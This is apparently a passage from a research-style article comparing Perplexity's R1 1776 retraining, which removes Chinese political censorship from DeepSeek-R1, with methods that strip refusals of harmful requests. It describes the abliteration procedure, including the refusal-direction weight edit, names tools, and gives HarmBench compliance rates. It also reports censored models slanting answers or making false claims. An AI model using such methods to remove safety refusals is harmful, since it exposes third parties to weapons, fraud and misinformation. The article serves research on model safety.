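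A fairer test would include questions about other countries. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and 100 on sensitive American ones, and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on China but not on the United States. A copy hosted by Amazon did not stand out on either, so results for the original R1 also depend on how it is accessed. The same test could show whether R1 1776 is unusual on China alone, but not which models are right. The comparison group was also mostly Western, and another group might give different results, according to the paper.

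### What can remain when a model stops refusing

A model can answer a question and still mislead. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found in February 2025 that the original R1 often gave long answers that left out facts, avoided sensitive terms or dismissed criticism as "bias". *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also reports that censored Chinese models often deflect questions or make false claims.

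Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 22% of the DeepSeek model's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some of these errors may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than censorship, but a test that only counts refusals would miss them either way.

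A model can also pick up slant from the text it learns from, before anyone trains it to refuse. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the material.

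Waight and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on state-scripted articles to see how they affected its answers. When asked about China in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 articles gave a more favourable answer than the unmodified model almost 80% of the time. The researchers then put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers cannot see what OpenAI trained on, so they infer the link to state media from several kinds of evidence.

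Newer models show the same pattern. On the project's website, *Model Audit* gives results for nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all nine were more favourable about leaders and institutions when the question was in Chinese. The analysis leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, so refusals don't explain the slant. The gap on China was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro only because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the Chinese government.

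Nor is the problem confined to China or to Chinese companies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that leading American and Chinese models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. (The Board is the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

None of these studies tested R1 1776, but they give reason to expect that some slant survived in it, especially in Chinese. Perplexity retrained a finished model and could not change the text DeepSeek had originally trained it on. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that R1's censorship merely covers a neutral model, though it also denies that the censorship is permanent. The Llama experiment supports that second point. If a few thousand articles can push a small model towards Beijing's view, Perplexity's 40,000 examples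 may have pushed R1 some way in the other direction. Comparing R1 1776's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English would be a simple way to find out how far.

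## How does this differ from removing refusals of harmful requests?

Perplexity trained R1 to discuss a limited set of topics that most other models already discuss. People who "uncensor" a model usually want one that never refuses, even when asked for help with weapons or fraud. R1 1776 is weak evidence about that broader change, partly because the original R1 refused so few harmful requests.

### Local and global censorship

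Naseh and colleagues use the term *local censorship* for a restriction, such as refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square, that one model shows and a set of reference models does not. *Global censorship* is a restriction that nearly all the reference models share, such as refusing to explain how to make explosives. The reference models include OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

These definitions describe how common a restriction is, not whether it is justified. They also depend on which models are compared. If the reference models had all been Chinese, some of R1's political censorship might have counted as global. Local restrictions also exist outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused Russian-language questions about political figures.

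Models' refusals still reflect this distinction. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues found that the models they tested mostly agreed on which illegal activities to refuse but differed sharply on politics.

Some requests are both politically sensitive and harmful. Naseh and colleagues found that many prompts in the older China-related set asked for something harmful; o3-mini-high refused about 83% of that set. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used a similar set of 340 prompts and considered a refusal rate of 30–40% reasonable, because some of the prompts incited insurrection or serious crimes. So there is no agreed refusal rate that shows a model has lost its political censorship but still refuses harmful requests.

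This matters for R1 1776 because Perplexity chose its training prompts by topic. If some of the 40,000 prompts were harmful requests involving Chinese politics, the training may have taught the model to comply with such requests. Outsiders cannot check, since the prompts are not public.

### Retraining compared with abliteration

Perplexity trained R1 to imitate new answers. A common way to remove harm refusals is abliteration, which needs no new answers. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes the procedure. Someone runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, records its internal activations, and subtracts the average for one group from the average for the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r that is linked to refusing. The tool then replaces a weight matrix W with

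W′ = W − α r rᵀ W,

where α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the original matrix produced an output y. With α = 1, the new output is y − r(r · y), which has no component along r, so that part of the network can no longer add to the refusal signal. The edit affects every prompt, and because many sorts of harmful request went into finding r, it weakens refusals in general.

The same method can serve either purpose. DECCP, one of the tools Young tested, was originally built to remove Chinese censorship, and anyone with a set of harmful answers could use ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to give them.

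But abliteration seems poorly suited to R1's censorship, which consists almost entirely of party-line answers. Other Chinese models also censor without refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four of them and found that they deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested abliteration on two censored Qwen3 models, using questions that the models often answered falsely. Abliteration was not among the most effective techniques, and no technique removed all the falsehoods. The researchers expected abliteration to do much better on questions that the models always refuse.

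The answers that replace the refusals also differ. A more accurate answer about Tiananmen Square or Qin Yongmin is better, and readers can check it against other sources, but a more accurate answer to a request for help making a weapon is more dangerous. Preserving the model's reasoning is therefore an advantage when a developer removes political censorship, but it adds to the risk when someone removes harm refusals.

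Removing political censorship and removing refusals of harmful requests draw objections from different people. Answers like R1 1776's would break China's rules for public AI services, and some users consider the model biased against China. Microsoft warns in the model card for its MAI-DS-R1 that the model's political answers could conflict with local laws. Most developers object to removing harm refusals because the victims may be people who never used the model. Young supports research on removing these refusals, arguing that defenders need to know how easily it can be done, and lists security testing and fiction among the legitimate uses of uncensored models.

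*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) argues that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends largely on the observer's values. It points out that the same technique could help a dissident find banned information or a criminal write phishing messages. This is a fair point about the technique, but it doesn't make the two uses equally harmful.

### Did R1 1776 keep its harm refusals?

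R1 1776 seems to have kept most of R1's refusals of harmful requests, though R1 did not have many. Microsoft tested both models and MAI-DS-R1 on 320 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table shows how often each model's final answer did what the prompt asked. Microsoft does not give the number of prompts in each category, so the numbers shown here are inferred from the rates.

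| Type of request | Prompts | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 54 | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 18.9% | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| Copyright violations | 80 | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Harassment | 21 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
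| All | 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

R1 1776 complied with 154 of the requests and R1 with 141. The gap of four percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Misinformation accounts for eight of the 13 extra requests. If the retraining did weaken any harm refusals, the effect would probably appear in this category, because requests for political propaganda resemble the political questions that Perplexity trained the model to answer.

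The true gap may be somewhat larger. Microsoft's rates are consistent with a denominator of all 320 prompts, so it probably counted the answers it could not parse (20 from R1 1776 and four from R1) as harmless. Without those answers, the rates are 51.3% for R1 1776 and 44.6% for R1, a gap of 1.7 standard errors.

Microsoft also found harmful content in 32.5% of R1 1776's chains of thought and 39.4% of R1's. R1 1776's lower rate is probably an artefact of parsing failures, of which it had 67 and R1 had 26. With those excluded, the rates are 41.1% for R1 1776 and 42.9% for R1.

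Other tests confirm that R1 was weak at refusing harmful requests before Perplexity modified it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also used HarmBench and found that R1 gave harmful responses to 58.8% of the misinformation requests. Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model, complied with 3.6% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and refused everything else. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, about 10% of R1's responses were unsafe with the company's external filter, which does not come with the downloadable weights, and more than 20% were unsafe without it.

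Rager and colleagues list 21 categories of harmful or risky request. The 8-bit version of the smaller R1 1776 70B refused 17 of them, including weapons, self-harm, fraud, human trafficking and content involving minors. It answered requests about drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction, all of which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also answered. But these results are poor evidence of how the retraining affected harm refusals. Political refusals had come back in this quantised version, and quantisation may have restored some harm refusals too.

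MAI-DS-R1 shows that a developer can remove political censorship and strengthen harm refusals in the same model. Its 110,000 safety training examples came from Tulu 3, an open collection of training data. The model answered about as many of the blocked political prompts as R1 1776, yet complied with less than half as many harmful requests, a difference of more than six standard errors. Its refusals were weakest on cybercrime, where it complied with 20 of 52 requests.

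### Are political and harm refusals separate inside a model?

Microsoft's result shows that training can reduce political censorship while increasing refusals of harmful requests. It does not show whether the two behaviours depend on the same internal signals, which matters to anyone who wants to remove one without adding thousands of training examples to preserve the other.

Cyberey and Evans found that three small Qwen models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, skipped their chain of thought on 60–75% of politically sensitive prompts but only 2–5% of harmful ones. They also found an internal direction that controlled whether the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning, and used it to make the model reason about subjects it had refused to discuss. When Naseh and colleagues tested the same models with their own prompts, they found censorship in no more than 0.3% of replies.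 The rates clearly depend on the test, so the contrast between political and harmful prompts within Cyberey and Evans's test is more informative than the rates themselves.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* measured the cosine of the angle between a direction linked to political sensitivity and one linked to harm refusals. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 in four of five models, including a small DeepSeek model. In the fifth, Zhipu's GLM-4, it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but fell to 0.16 when the political direction came from a broader set of prompts. These results suggest that political sensitivity and harm refusals are separate in these models, but don't prove it, because perpendicular directions can still interact in more complicated ways.

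The same paper also tested the effect of suppressing the political direction. In GLM-4, the small DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the share of accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%. This is a difference of only two answers out of 32, but the edit did no obvious damage. In Qwen3-8B, 72% of the answers became confused, for example by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. That model seems to store some of its knowledge of these events along the same direction as its political sensitivity, so suppressing the direction also damages that knowledge.

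García-Ferrero and colleagues ran the most direct test. They shifted models' activations away from political refusal during text generation, without changing the weights, and counted party-line answers and evasions as refusals too. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, political refusals fell from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another standard test. In two 4-billion-parameter models, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other.

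The researchers suggest that larger models represent the two kinds of refusal more distinctly. This is plausible and would be good news for a model of R1's size, but three models are too few to establish it, and the 80-billion-parameter model also has a different architecture from the other two. The 99% figure comes from the best of eight set-ups. The other seven left harm refusals at between 81% and 92%, so separating the two kinds of refusal took some care even in the large model.

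### What other uncensoring methods cost

How much abliteration hurts performance depends heavily on the tool. Young tested three tools on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Heretic lowered scores on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, by an average of 7.8 percentage points, while DECCP and ErisForge lowered them by less than 0.3. Most of Heretic's average drop comes from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. With DECCP, the same model's score rose to 72.4%.

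Removing refusals therefore does not by itself seem to ruin a model's mathematics. But Young reports refusal rates only for Heretic, so DECCP and ErisForge may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals. Even after Heretic was applied, Yi refused 25 of 100 harmful requests, though that count probably includes some answers that only added a disclaimer. Young tested no model above 14 billion parameters and none with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. R1 is far larger and has that design.

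Steering activations also reduced performance. In García-Ferrero and colleagues' large model, the set-up that best preserved harm refusals barely changed the score on GSM8K, a test of simple arithmetic, which went from 96.7% to 96.1%. But the score on difficult engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%, the lowest of all eight set-ups.

### How far the result carries over

R1 1776 is arguably evidence about uncensoring in general. Models often already have the knowledge that they withhold, so removing a refusal mainly changes when they use it. Perplexity's retraining, Microsoft's retraining, activation steering and two of the three abliteration tools all left average GSM8K scores within a point of the original. If refusing and reasoning were closely linked, at least some of these changes should have lowered scores more.

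However, R1 1776 probably kept most of its harm refusals, so its reasoning scores cannot show how removing them would affect reasoning. The two behaviours also seem to involve reasoning differently. To undo R1's political censorship, Perplexity mainly had to restore the missing chain of thought. The small models that Cyberey and Evans studied usually did reason about harmful requests, and sometimes wrote that they should decline because of their guidelines. Removing that kind of refusal means changing the conclusion of the reasoning, which could have side effects that Perplexity's training did not have.

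R1 1776 is some evidence that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow set of harmful answers could leave its reasoning mostly intact, since only the training data would differ. It provides very little evidence about abliteration, for which Young's measurements are a better guide even though they come from smaller models. A more useful experiment would abliterate R1 itself and compare it with R1 1776 on the same reasoning tests and harmful requests.
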